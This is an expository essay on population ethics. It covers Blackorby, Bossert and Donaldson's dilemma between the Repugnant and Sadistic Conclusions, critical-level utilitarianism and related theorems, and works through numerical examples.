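# The choice between the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion: Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's dilemma in population ethics

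## Setting up the comparison: utilities, critical levels and the 1997 paper

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy and welfare economics concerned with how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people live. Such comparisons are needed whenever a decision changes how many people will exist, as spending on prenatal care, child allowances and aid to poor countries can. If the same people exist in both outcomes, one can ask which outcome is better for each person. This method fails when some people exist in only one of the outcomes, so another rule is needed to decide whether a small, happy population is better than a large, less happy one.

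The obvious rule for comparing populations is to add up everyone's well-being. This implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a small population with excellent lives, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Rules that avoid it tend to imply what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives is sometimes better than adding people with good ones. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson showed that under fairly mild conditions a rule must imply one or the other.

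### Lifetime utility, the neutral life and the critical level

The theory starts by assigning each person a *lifetime utility*, a number that measures how well their whole life goes for them. It leaves open whether pleasure, satisfied desires or something else makes a life go well. A *neutral life*, which is as good for the person as a life without any experiences, has utility zero. Lives with utility above zero are worth living, and lives with utility below zero are not.

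It matters that the utility number covers a person's whole life. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average utility. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) point out in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* that, when applied to a single period, it recommends painlessly killing anyone below the average, so long as nobody else is affected. Using lifetime utilities avoids this problem, because killing shortens a person's life but does not remove that person from the count.

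A *population principle* ranks outcomes by goodness, including outcomes with different numbers of people. An outcome is a complete history of the world. The three economists assume that the ranking covers every pair of outcomes and is transitive, meaning that if x is no worse than y, and y is no worse than z, then x is no worse than z. They also assume that the ranking depends only on the utilities of the people who ever live, and not on who has which utility. "10 people at 100" is therefore all the information needed to rank an outcome.

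The *critical level* for an outcome is the utility an added person must have for the new outcome to be exactly as good as the old one, when everyone else is unaffected. Under *total utilitarianism*, which ranks populations by the sum of utilities, the critical level is always zero. Under average utilitarianism it equals the current average, which can be a serious flaw. If two people have utilities of 6 and −14, the critical level is −4, so adding a third person at −2 counts as an improvement even though that person's life is not worth living. A positive critical level may err in the other direction. If it is 5, adding a person at 3 makes the outcome worse, even though the newcomer's life is worth living and no one else is affected.

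Parfit had proposed fixed critical levels from 1976 on. Blackorby and Donaldson (1984) axiomatized the idea in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*. The simplest version, critical-level utilitarianism, subtracts one fixed critical level from each person's utility and adds up the results.

### The two conclusions, stated exactly

A principle implies the *Repugnant Conclusion* if, for every population size n, every positive utility h and every utility l strictly between zero and h, there is a larger size m such that m people at l are better than n people at h. Here h can be as high as one likes and l as close to zero. Arrhenius, paraphrasing Parfit, suggests that lives near zero might consist of assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak.

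A principle avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if there is even one choice of n, h and l for which no larger number of people at l is better than n people at h. Because this requirement is weak, theorems showing that a principle fails to meet it are rather strong.

The literature uses the name "Sadistic Conclusion" for two forms of the conclusion. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, defines the *addition form*. It holds if, for some base population C, some group A of people with positive utility and some group B of people with negative utility, C together with B is better than C together with A. A and B may differ in size, and C may be empty.

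The *whole-population form* comes from the 2001 paper by Blackorby and colleagues. It holds if, for every population size n and every negative utility, there is a larger size m and a positive utility such that n people at the negative level are better than m people at the positive level. This form has no base population, and it requires this wrong ranking for every population of equally bad lives.

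The whole-population form implies the addition form. If a principle has the whole-population form, then a population B of one person at −1 is better than a population A of some number of people at some positive utility. This is a case of the addition form in which the base population C is empty, which Arrhenius allows. If C must contain people, the implication needs a further assumption, such as *existence independence*, which says that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on whether people unaffected by the choice exist. Adding the same people to both A and B then leaves the ranking unchanged.

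Average utilitarianism is a counterexample to the reverse implication. Suppose there is one person at 100. Adding one person at −1 gives an average of 49.5, while adding two people at 1 gives an average of 34. Adding the bad life gives the higher average, so average utilitarianism has the addition form. It cannot have the whole-population form, because any population of equally good lives has a higher average than any population of equally bad lives.

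The same split occurs with a principle that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed, which multiplies average utility by a factor that grows ever more slowly with population size. Arrhenius works through the same additions with a factor of 1.9 for two people and 2.71 for three. Adding the bad life gives a value of about 94, and adding the two good lives gives about 92.

One paper therefore lists Ng's principle as avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion and the other lists it as implying it, and both are right on their own definitions. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson credit their definition to Arrhenius, but it is much closer to what he calls the *Strong* Sadistic Conclusion: for any population of people with bad lives, some population of people with good lives is worse. They later changed their terms. *Critical-Level Population Principles and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002) treats the sadistic and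 strong sadistic conclusions separately, and the abstract of *The axiomatic approach to population ethics* (2003), the published version of the 2001 paper, uses the phrase "priority for lives worth living" instead.

### What the 1997 article argued

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's *Critical-Level Utilitarianism and the Population-Ethics Dilemma* appeared in *Economics and Philosophy* in 1997, thirteen years after the paper that introduced critical-level principles and three years before Arrhenius's theorem. Blackorby and Donaldson were then at the University of British Columbia, and Bossert was at the University of Nottingham.

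The word "dilemma" in the 1997 paper's title could be misread as the famous choice between the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions, which came later. Arrhenius cites pages 210–211 for a different choice, between the Repugnant Conclusion and the *mere addition principle*, which holds that adding lives worth living, with no effect on anyone else, never makes an outcome worse. According to Arrhenius, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson argue there that if we must either accept the Repugnant Conclusion or reject mere addition, we should reject mere addition. Arrhenius also quotes their view, from page 210, that all ethically attractive principles have a weak aversion to inequality, the premise needed to show that the choice is forced.

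This is consistent with *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (1997), in which Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson recommend a critical level above neutrality to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and refer the reader to the article for more on critical-level utilitarianism.

Arrhenius's theorem was already circulating when the 1997 article appeared. The article's reference list includes it as a 1997 University of Toronto manuscript, and Arrhenius thanks all three economists for comments on drafts. But the citations place the theorem that sets the Repugnant Conclusion against the Sadistic Conclusion in later work. When Blackorby and colleagues state it in 2001, they cite their own 2000 discussion paper, which they published in 2002, and a version also appears in their 2005 book. The 2001 theorem relies on *utility independence*, the condition that the ranking does not depend on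 how well off unaffected people are, though it may depend on how many there are. The safest reading is therefore that the 1997 article makes the case for a positive critical level, and that the theorem about the consequences of such a level came later.

### Why mere addition leads to the Repugnant Conclusion

The clearest proof is in Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*. They use *Pareto plus*, R. I. Sikora's (1978) principle that adding a person with a life worth living makes an outcome better if nobody else is affected. This principle is slightly stronger than mere addition. They combine it with two assumptions about populations of the same size.

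- *Weak inequality aversion*: an equal distribution is at least as good as any other distribution with the same total among the same number of people.
- *Minimal increasingness*: if everyone has the same utility, raising that common level makes the outcome better.

Begin with 10 people at 100 and aim for a population at 2.

| Outcome | Total utility | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | |
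| 10 people at 100 and 981 people at 1 | 1,981 | Better, by Pareto plus |
| 991 people at about 1.999 | 1,981 | At least as good, by weak inequality aversion |
| 991 people at 2 | 1,982 | Better, by minimal increasingness |

By transitivity, 991 people at 2 are better than 10 people at 100.

Nothing depends on these particular numbers. For n people at h and a target level l, choose a level d between zero and l for the added people. Then add r people at d, where

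r > n(h − l) / (l − d).

This inequality holds exactly when the average after the addition is below l. In the example, r must be greater than 10 × 98 / 1 = 980, so the smallest whole number that works is 981. With a target of 0.01 and added lives at 0.005, the number needed rises to 199,981. The number needed is always finite, so the Repugnant Conclusion follows in full.

The weaker mere addition principle would also be enough. If adding the 981 people does not make things worse, then in a complete ranking the second row is at least as good as the first, and the last step is still a strict improvement. The argument also comes close to total utilitarianism without assuming it. If the added people have utility 0.001 instead of 1, then only 491 of them are needed, and the final population is 501 people at utility 2, the smallest population at that level whose total exceeds 1,000.

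The argument depends on weak inequality aversion. Blackorby and colleagues mention a principle, Theodore Sider's "geometrism", that satisfies the other assumptions and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. When all utilities are positive, it gives the best-off person a weight of one, the next a weight of k, the next k², and so on, with k between zero and one. If k is one half, a population at 2 has a value below 4 however large it gets, whereas 10 people at 100 have a value of nearly 200. But the principle can favour inequality even when that lowers the total. Two people at 10 each have a value of 15, while two people at 12 and 7 have a value of 15.5. Arrhenius notes that Sider does not endorse the principle, for this kind of reason.

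*Same-number utilitarianism* ranks populations of equal size by their total utility and leaves open how populations of different sizes compare. A more general version applies a fixed increasing function to each utility before adding. Blackorby and colleagues prove that any such principle that satisfies Pareto plus implies the Repugnant Conclusion, whether the function favours equality, inequality or neither. This is because, with enough added people, the gain from raising each of them from d to l outweighs the loss to the original few.

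We can restate the result in terms of critical levels. Suppose every outcome has a critical level, and that raising one person's utility while lowering nobody's is always an improvement. If some outcome has a critical level of 5, adding a person with utility 3 makes it worse, so mere addition fails. If every critical level is zero or below, adding anyone with a life worth living makes the outcome better. Rejecting mere addition is therefore equivalent to accepting a positive critical level for at least one outcome. A principle that is weakly averse to inequality needs such a level to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

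### The case for rejecting mere addition

Despite Sikora's name for the principle, Blackorby and colleagues deny that it is akin to the ordinary Pareto principle, on which an outcome is better if somebody gains and nobody loses. They argue that people who never exist have no interests, so it makes no sense to say that a person gains by coming into existence with a good life. In the 2001 paper they add that people who say they are glad to have been born cannot mean that existence is better for them than non-existence.

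This removes one argument for mere addition but does not show that mere addition is false. A total utilitarian can agree that the newcomer gains nothing and still hold that the world is better with another good life in it. The argument applies equally to bad lives. The three economists accept that adding a person whose life is not worth living makes an outcome worse, yet on their view that person does not lose by coming into existence either. Something other than the interests of possible people has to explain why they treat the two cases differently. Their reason seems to come from the theorem itself, since they find the Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable and say that they accept violations of Pareto plus to avoid it.

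Parfit gave a more direct reason to doubt mere addition. In comments that Arrhenius reports, he rejected the principle for cases in which the added people have lives only just worth living, and thought most people would find it easy to believe that such an addition makes things worse. The 981 people at 1 are such a case, so someone who shares Parfit's reaction will reject the proof's first step.

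The philosopher Erik Carlson (1998) treated the same problem as a choice among three options. In *Mere Addition and Two Trilemmas of Population Ethics*, he traces the trilemma to Parfit's "Mere Addition Paradox" and credits Ng with first stating it explicitly. As Arrhenius presents Ng's version, one must accept the Repugnant Conclusion, give up mere addition, or deny that an equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower total. Carlson argues that one of these options is less unattractive than Parfit and others had claimed. He also sets out a second trilemma, roughly a mirror image of the first, that had apparently gone unnoticed.

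Arrhenius records that Carlson also had some doubts about whether the Sadistic Conclusion is unacceptable. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson have a similar doubt about a related claim, the "reverse repugnant conclusion", on which any population in misery is better than some larger population of lives only slightly below neutral. Every principle that implies the whole-population form of the Sadistic Conclusion also implies this claim, since lowering equally good lives to just below zero makes them worse. In their 2001 paper, they cite Carlson on the reverse repugnant conclusion, say that it is difficult to see why it is repugnant, and leave it out of their tests.

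## Checking total and critical-level utilitarianism against both conclusions

Total utilitarianism gives a population the value

V = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ,

where u₁ is the first person's utility, and so on. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts the critical level a from each term:

V = (u₁ − a) + (u₂ − a) + … + (uₙ − a).

With a = 30, the level that Blackorby and colleagues use for illustration in their 2001 paper, the two formulas give these values:

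| Population | Total utilitarianism | Critical level of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 1,001 people at 1 | 1,001 | −29,029 |
| 1 person at −30 | −30 | −60 |
| 4 people at 10 | 40 | −80 |

Under total utilitarianism, a population of 1,001 people at wellbeing level 1 is better than one of 10 people at level 100. In general, a population of m people at a low positive level l is better than one of n people at a higher level h whenever m exceeds nh/l. Since nh/l is always finite, total utilitarianism implies the Repugnant Conclusion. It avoids both forms of the Sadistic Conclusion because adding good lives always raises the total and adding bad lives always lowers it.

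With a critical level of 30, each person at 1 contributes −29. Adding more of them makes the outcome worse, so no population at that level is better than the ten people at 100, and the principle avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But people at 10 also contribute a negative amount, −20 each. Adding three of them is exactly as bad as adding one person at −30, and adding four is worse.

To get the general condition, take n people at a negative utility x and m people at a positive utility e below a. The bad lives are better when

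n(x − a) > m(e − a).

Both sides are negative. Reversing the signs and dividing by a − e gives

m > n(a − x) / (a − e).

The right-hand side is finite for any n and x, and for any positive a there is a positive e smaller than a. Every positive critical level therefore implies the Sadistic Conclusion in its whole-population form. If a is zero or negative, every life worth living adds value, and enough such lives will outweigh any population of excellent lives, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. Therefore, no fixed critical level avoids both conclusions.

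### Choosing the critical level

A critical level just above zero avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only technically. It still implies what Greaves, in *Population axiology*, calls the Weak Repugnant Conclusion: for any population, however good, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely above the critical level.

| Critical level | People needed to beat 10 people at 100 | People at 0.5 needed to be worse than one person at −30 |
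|---|---|---|
| 1 | 991 people at 2 | 63 |
| 10 | 901 people at 11 | 5 |
| 30 | 701 people at 31 | 3 |
| 60 | 401 people at 61 | 2 |

At a = 1, a large enough population at 2 is still better than one at 100, and anyone who objected to this for a population at 1 will hardly accept it at 2. The Sadistic Conclusion is comparatively mild here, since it involves only good lives below 1, and it takes 63 people at 0.5 before adding them is worse than adding one life at −30. At a = 30, each person in the larger population has utility 31. Greaves notes that if a life at 31 is fairly good, it may not be counterintuitive that enough such lives are better than a few excellent ones.

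But if a life at 31 is fairly good, a life at 29 is nearly as good, and with a = 30, 61 people at 29 are a worse population than one person at −30. It is hard to find a critical level that is good enough to make a vast number of slightly better lives unobjectionable, but poor enough that adding slightly worse lives is a real loss. A defender of a positive critical level needs both.

### Existence independence and the fixed critical level

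Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson accept existence independence, so they reject a critical level that changes with the size or well-being of the population, which might otherwise do better. They defend existence independence with a story in which a small group leaves Earth on a spaceship, drifts for several generations and settles on a planet of a distant star. The colonists lose contact with Earth, and from then on neither group's actions affect the other.

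Suppose the colonists face a decision that will affect how many of them there will be. If the population principle satisfies existence independence, they can apply it to themselves alone. If it satisfies only utility independence, the right decision may depend on how many people live on Earth. Under average utilitarianism, it may also depend on how well off those people are.

The same problem arises on Earth. Blackorby and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which a parent has a disabled child. Spending extra resources on the child gives the parent a utility of 6 and the child 5. Having a second child and spending the resources on that child instead gives the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The average also includes Euclid, who is long dead. If Euclid's lifetime utility was 4, average utility is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so having one child is better. If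 it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having two is better. An average utilitarian parent would have to find out how Euclid's life went before deciding whether to have another child.

Under critical-level utilitarianism, Euclid contributes the same amount to both outcomes, so that contribution doesn't affect the comparison. The one-child outcome is better if 11 − 2a is greater than 12 − 3a, that is, when a is above 1. Total utilitarianism favours having the second child, by 12 to 11, which the three economists think conflicts with many people's moral intuition.

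Existence independence implies that if one outcome has a critical level, every outcome has the same one. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) prove this in two steps in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*. Suppose that population A has a critical level of 30, so that A with an extra person at 30 is as good as A alone. Existence independence implies that the two sides remain equally good if we add any other population B to both, and also if we then remove A from both. B with an extra person at 30 is therefore as good as B alone, so B also has a critical level of 30.

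Their full result adds three axioms: the ordinary Pareto principle, indifference to who has which utility, and *continuity*, which requires that small changes in utilities not cause sudden jumps in a ranking of populations of the same size.

The only principles that satisfy all of these axioms have the form

V = [g(u₁) − g(a)] + … + [g(uₙ) − g(a)],

where g is a continuous, increasing function with g(0) = 0. This is critical-level *generalized* utilitarianism. If g is a straight line, it reduces to the simple version. If g flattens out as utility rises, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off.

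The proof first shows that populations of the same size must be ranked by a sum of transformed utilities. It then compares populations of different sizes by adding people at the critical level to the smaller one until the sizes match, which leaves its value unchanged. The same method gives another way to derive the Sadistic Conclusion. With a = 30, one person at −30 is as good as that person together with three people at 30. These four people have a total utility of 60, while four people at 10 have a total of 40, so the one person at −30 is better than the four people at 10.

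Transforming the utilities changes the numbers but does not avoid the Sadistic Conclusion. If g gives suffering extra weight by doubling negative utilities and leaving positive ones alone, then with a = 30, adding one person at −30 contributes −90. Adding five people at 10 is worse than that, whereas four were enough without the transformation. Since g is increasing, a life between zero and the critical level always makes a negative contribution, so adding enough of these lives is worse than adding any given population of bad lives.

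The strength of this result depends on how far one accepts existence independence. The space colony example favours the axiom because the two groups have nothing to do with each other. But the axiom also covers unaffected neighbours, and an egalitarian who thinks a gap in well-being between a newcomer and the neighbours is bad in itself will reject it. Blackorby and colleagues admit that one could argue for utility independence instead, on the ground that the total number of people who ever live matters.

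The case for independence is stronger for the dead than for the colonists, because no decision affects the dead and nobody knows much about most of their lives. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) had already characterized the critical-level generalized principles with an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead.

Independence also lets these principles avoid an objection to some of their rivals. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, examine views on which each extra person adds less value as the population grows. They show that such views imply many instances of the Repugnant Conclusion if humanity has a long and prosperous future and adding someone very well off by today's standards never makes things worse. The argument does not apply to critical-level principles, because under them an extra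 person's contribution never depends on anyone else.

### The case for accepting the Sadistic Conclusion

Anyone who accepts existence independence and the other axioms must choose between a critical level that implies the Repugnant Conclusion and one that implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues choose the second and give two reasons in their 2001 paper.

The first is that the Sadistic Conclusion results from adding people when doing so is already bad under the principle. One person at −30 has a value of −60. Replacing that person with one person at 10 raises the value to −20, so the good life is better than the bad one under the principle. Adding a second person at 10 lowers the value to −40, a third lowers it to −60 and a fourth to −80. Nobody following the principle would choose to make these additions.

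This explains the ranking but does not make it more acceptable. If the only options are one person at −30 and four people at 10, it does not help that one person at 10 would have been better still. A total utilitarian could defend the Repugnant Conclusion in the same way. Ten people at 1 are worse than ten people at 100, but each further person at 1 is an improvement, and after 991 such improvements the larger population is better. If it is enough to show that each step is better or worse according to the principle, both conclusions are acceptable.

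Second, they argue that the best available option is what matters in practice. If average utility is above the critical level in at least one available outcome, the best outcome under critical-level utilitarianism is also the best under a restricted version that the three economists designed to avoid both conclusions. With a = 30, if 10 people at 100 are an option, nobody has to choose between one person at −30 and four at 10. They conclude that we need not worry about the Sadistic Conclusion if the average utility of everyone who ever lives is above the critical level.

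This reply works for the whole-population form of the conclusion but not for Arrhenius's addition form. Suppose ten people at 100 will exist whatever we do, and we must add either one person at −30 or four people at 10. With a = 30, adding the bad life gives a value of 640, and adding the four good lives gives 620. Average utility is about 88 in the first case and 74 in the second, both far above the critical level. The restricted version gives the same ranking, because it uses the ordinary critical-level formula whenever the average is above a. We could avoid the choice only if we were allowed to add nobody, which has a value of 700.

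Their case therefore rests mainly on the drawbacks of the alternative. They think existence independence matters more than avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion, and they point out that without it, ranking outcomes that affect only present and future people may require information about the long dead. They also suspect that decision makers, lacking this information, will behave as if they accepted existence independence. This is a good reason to want existence independence, but it does not favour a positive critical level over a critical level of zero, since total utilitarianism satisfies it too.

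Arrhenius has a further objection that involves no bad lives. In one outcome, ten childless adults all have utility 10. In another, they have fifteen children, who make their parents' lives better, and all twenty-five people have utility 20. The second population is larger and perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than anyone in the first. With a critical level of a = 30, critical-level utilitarianism gives the first outcome a value of −200 and the second −250, so it ranks the second as worse.

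Both total and average utilitarianism rank the second outcome higher. Some people reject mere addition because poor newcomers lower the average or create inequality, but neither reason applies here, since the average doubles and everyone is equal. The only remaining objection is that lives at 20 are not good enough to be worth adding. A lower critical level would avoid this result, but it would bring back the Weak Repugnant Conclusion at a lower standard of living.

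### The case for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The other option is to set the critical level at zero and accept that enough lives barely worth living are better than a few excellent ones. Michael Huemer defends this view in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008). He argues that several arguments lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, that opposition to it rests only on intuition, and that theories designed to avoid it have even more counterintuitive consequences. He thinks that if we have to give up some intuition, the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion is among the best candidates.

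Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, collect several reasons to distrust the intuition, many of them from Huemer:

- People cannot intuitively grasp very large numbers, and they are bad at seeing how many small values add up.
- They may imagine themselves as members of the populations they compare, which biases them towards the better-off one.
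- They may mistake a life barely worth living for a bad life. The standard examples encourage this, since they may describe lives that are in fact not worth living.

These reasons matter here only if they weaken the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion more than the intuition against the Sadistic Conclusion. The point about large numbers does this to some extent, because the full Repugnant Conclusion may involve billions of people, while comparing one life at −30 with four lives at 10 doesn't require imagining large numbers. But we can imagine 1,001 people, and many of us will still prefer 10 people at 100.

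The point about self-interest applies to both, since anyone imagining themselves in the two populations would rather be at 10 than at −30. The third reason is the most useful to a total utilitarian. If we have been thinking of barely good lives as bad, correcting the mistake makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept and the Sadistic Conclusion harder, because the lives that a positive critical level counts against an outcome are better than we imagined.

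Besides the Repugnant Conclusion, total utilitarianism implies that 10 people at −100 together with 2,001 people at 1 are better than 10 people at 100, since the totals are 1,001 and 1,000. Arrhenius calls the general version, in which the larger population also contains many terrible lives, the *very repugnant conclusion*. A positive critical level still allows this kind of trade-off, but the compensating lives must be better. With a = 30, the 2,001 people would have to be at 31.

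Zuber and 28 co-authors, including Ng and Greaves, take a more modest position than Huemer. Their statement's main claim is that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They take no position on the conclusion itself, on total utilitarianism, or on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable. They also report that Parfit came to think, late in his career, that it is a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

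If this is right, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson cannot treat avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as a fixed requirement and derive a positive critical level from it. But a defender of a positive critical level can use Parfit's point too, because the Sadistic Conclusion also follows from premises that many people find attractive.

Some of the 29 authors add that the Repugnant Conclusion may never matter in practice, because the enormous population it requires may be impossible. This resembles Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's second reason for tolerating the Sadistic Conclusion. The statement itself allows that someone could support a critical-level principle without mentioning the Repugnant Conclusion, because they find independence plausible and mere addition implausible in realistic cases.

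Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, go further and argue that no plausible principle avoids repugnance. They observe that the usual definition compares two populations as if nobody else ever lived, whereas any real decision leaves some people unaffected. Their wider definition allows for an unaffected background population. In one of their examples, ten people at welfare level −10 exist whatever happens, and the choice is between adding 10,000 people at one millionth and adding ten people at 9. Average utilitarianism favours adding the 10,000 barely good lives, because they raise the average to about −0.01, while the ten good lives raise it only to −0.5. Total utilitarianism favours adding the ten good lives.

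The example is effective against average utilitarians who thought they had escaped the Repugnant Conclusion. But the wider definition requires only that the ranking hold for *some* background population, however strange. Spears and Budolfson reply that unaffected people make no difference to whether a choice is repugnant. Someone who agrees has good reason to accept existence independence, which average utilitarianism violates. The example may therefore show only that average utilitarianism is the wrong way to avoid the conclusion.

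Critical-level utilitarianism with a positive critical level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion even on the wider definition, because the background population adds the same value to both sides of the comparison. Spears and Budolfson's main theorem does not cover it either. The theorem assumes at least one of two conditions: that one equal population of good lives is always better than another if it is larger and better off, or that any equal population of good lives is better than any equal population of bad ones. A positive critical level violates the first in Arrhenius's example of the parents, and the second whenever it implies the whole-population form of the Sadistic Conclusion. The theorem therefore leaves the original dilemma in place for these principles.

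To include them, Spears and Budolfson widen the definition again so that tiny gains to existing people count as well. With a = 30, adding ten people at 100 is worth 700. Adding ten people at −30 is worth −600, but if 1,300,001 existing people also gain 0.001 each, the total comes to slightly more than 700. Spears and Budolfson conclude that repugnance is unavoidable and so cannot count against any particular principle.

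The arithmetic is right, but this example concerns adding up small benefits in general, which is a problem even when population size is fixed. One can accept that tiny gains to existing people add up and still deny that creating barely good lives makes up for the loss of excellent ones. Even if every principle has some repugnant implication, some of these implications may be worse than others.

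## Proving that other principles face the same choice

No principle with a fixed critical level avoids both conclusions. In their 2005 book, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proved that the same is true of principles whose critical level varies, if they satisfy same-number utilitarianism. For example, the level could rise with population size, follow average well-being, or apply only to outcomes in which people are well off.

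Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, report Theorem 5.4 of the book, which shows that any principle that compares populations of the same size by total utility must imply the Repugnant Conclusion or the Sadistic Conclusion, given a "mild regularity condition". This condition is weaker than assuming that every outcome has a critical level. Franz and Spears (2020), in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, describe the theorem as covering the wider class of principles that add up transformed utilities. Both papers use the addition form of the Sadistic Conclusion and require at least one person in the base population.

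### A proof for the addition form

The proof is short if every outcome has a critical level. Take a principle that satisfies same-number utilitarianism and avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, so that adding good lives is never worse than adding bad ones. Suppose its critical level for 10 people at 100 is 5.

| Outcome | Total utility | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | |
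| 10 people at 100 and one at 5 | 1,005 | Equally good, because 5 is the critical level |
| 10 people at 100.6 and one at −1 | 1,005 | Equally good, by same-number utilitarianism |
| 10 people at 100.6 and 987 at 1 | 1,993 | At least as good, by avoidance of the Sadistic Conclusion |
| 997 people at 2 | 1,994 | Better, by same-number utilitarianism |

By transitivity, 997 people at 2 are better than 10 people at 100.

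The important step, from the second row to the third, takes 6 units from the newcomer and shares them among the original ten. The total stays the same, but the newcomer's life becomes a bad one. A principle that avoids the Sadistic Conclusion must then allow us to replace that bad life with any number of good lives.

Any other critical level would do. Let c be the critical level for n people at h, and let l be the target level. Choose a utility d between zero and l for the good lives and a negative utility x for the bad one. Raising each of the original people by (c − x)/n keeps the total the same when the newcomer drops from c to x. The number r of good lives must then satisfy

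r > [n(h − l) + c − x] / (l − d).

In the example, r must exceed 986, so it takes 987 people at 1. It would take 1,982 if the critical level were 1,000 instead of 5, and 932 if it were −50. The number is always finite, and the argument uses only one critical level at a time, so it works however critical levels vary between outcomes.

The bad life can also be as bad as we like. Suppose a principle has a critical level of 5 for 10 people at 100, and no number of people at 2 is better than those ten. If we set x to −1,000, then starting from 10 people at 200.5, adding one person at −1,000 must be better than adding 1,986 people at 1. A principle that satisfies same-number utilitarianism therefore cannot avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by accepting only mild cases of the Sadistic Conclusion.

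### What the assumptions rule out

The proof uses the critical level to connect the original ten people to a larger population. It relies on only half of the level's definition, that adding the person at 5 does not make the outcome worse. So a principle that satisfies same-number utilitarianism can avoid both conclusions only if, for some population of equally good lives, adding one more person makes the outcome worse however good that person's life is.

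Bossert and colleagues give an example of such a principle. It ranks every one-person outcome above every outcome with more people, and makes all other comparisons by total utility. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because no number of people at utility level 2 is better than one person at 100. It also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion as they define it, because adding anyone to a non-empty population results in at least two people, and the principle compares such outcomes by total utility.

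If we allow an empty base population, as Arrhenius does, this principle implies the Sadistic Conclusion, since it ranks one person at −1 above two people at 1. We can fix this by giving the special status only to one-person outcomes with positive utility. The revised principle avoids both conclusions whether or not the base population can be empty, so the theorem needs some regularity condition. But the revised principle also implies that adding someone at a million to a world with one person at 1 makes it worse, which is a good reason to accept the condition.

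Same-number utilitarianism is easier to question. In the third row, 6 units move from someone who has 5 to people who already have 100. Someone who gives priority to the worse off will think this makes the outcome worse. A larger gain to the original ten may compensate for the loss if that priority is limited, but no gain will if it is absolute.

*Maximin* ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, which gives that person absolute priority, and it avoids both conclusions. A population at utility 2 is worse than one at 100, whatever their sizes, and adding good lives never leaves the worst-off person with lower utility than adding bad lives does. But maximin implies that an outcome with a million people at 100 and one person at 1 is worse than an outcome with a million and one people at 2. Sider's geometrism also avoids both conclusions, but it sometimes favours inequality.

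### Avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion and accepting mere addition

Franz and Spears derive the dilemma without assuming same-number utilitarianism. Instead, they assume the Pareto principle and a form of continuity that also covers comparisons between populations of different sizes. They also assume *consistent expansion*, the condition that if adding some number of people at a given utility makes an outcome worse, then adding some larger number at that utility makes it worse still.

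Under these assumptions, any principle that violates mere addition implies the addition form of the Sadistic Conclusion. Average utilitarianism shows how the argument works. Start with one person at 100. Adding someone at 1 lowers the average, so mere addition fails. Adding someone at 0 is worse still and gives an average of 50, while adding two people at 0 gives an average of about 33. Because there is a gap between these averages, adding one bad life slightly below zero is still better than adding two good lives slightly above zero.

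To prove the converse, we need only assume that adding bad lives never makes an outcome better. If mere addition is true, adding good lives is at least as good as adding nobody, which is at least as good as adding bad lives.

For any principle that is weakly averse to inequality, mere addition leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, so avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion also leads to it. Maximin avoids this result because it violates consistent expansion. Under maximin, once one person at 0 has joined someone at 100, adding more people at 0 makes no difference.

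This matters because many people find one of the two requirements more convincing than the other. Franz and Spears quote Arrhenius describing avoidance of the Sadistic Conclusion as a "less controversial assumption" than mere addition. Someone might think that adding lives barely worth living can make things worse, but still find it absurd ever to prefer adding bad lives. If consistent expansion is true, these two views are incompatible.

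Franz and Spears think their result may give us more reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. It could equally lead us to tolerate the Sadistic Conclusion, at least in the cases this proof produces, where all the added lives are close to neutral. But someone who also accepts same-number utilitarianism can't defend the Sadistic Conclusion this way, given the example with a life at −1,000.

### Average and variable-value principles

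The philosopher Thomas Hurka suggested in 1983 that an extra person might matter less as the population grows. A principle could then resemble total utilitarianism for small populations and average utilitarianism for large ones. Ng's principle does this through the factor by which it multiplies average utility.

Blackorby and colleagues illustrate the idea in their 2001 paper with factors of 1, 2 and 2.6 for one, two and three people, and 3 for any larger population. Ten people at 100 then have a value of 300, and no population at 2 has a value above 6. If the factor were the square root of population size, which has no upper limit, 25,001 people at 2 would be better than 10 people at 100. In general, a principle of this kind avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if and only if the factor has an upper limit.

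But once the factor is close to its limit, the principle works much like average utilitarianism. With the factors above, adding one person at −1 to 10 people at 100 gives an average of about 90.8 and a value of about 272. Adding two people at 1 instead gives an average of 83.5 and a value of about 251. The principle therefore ranks adding the bad life higher.

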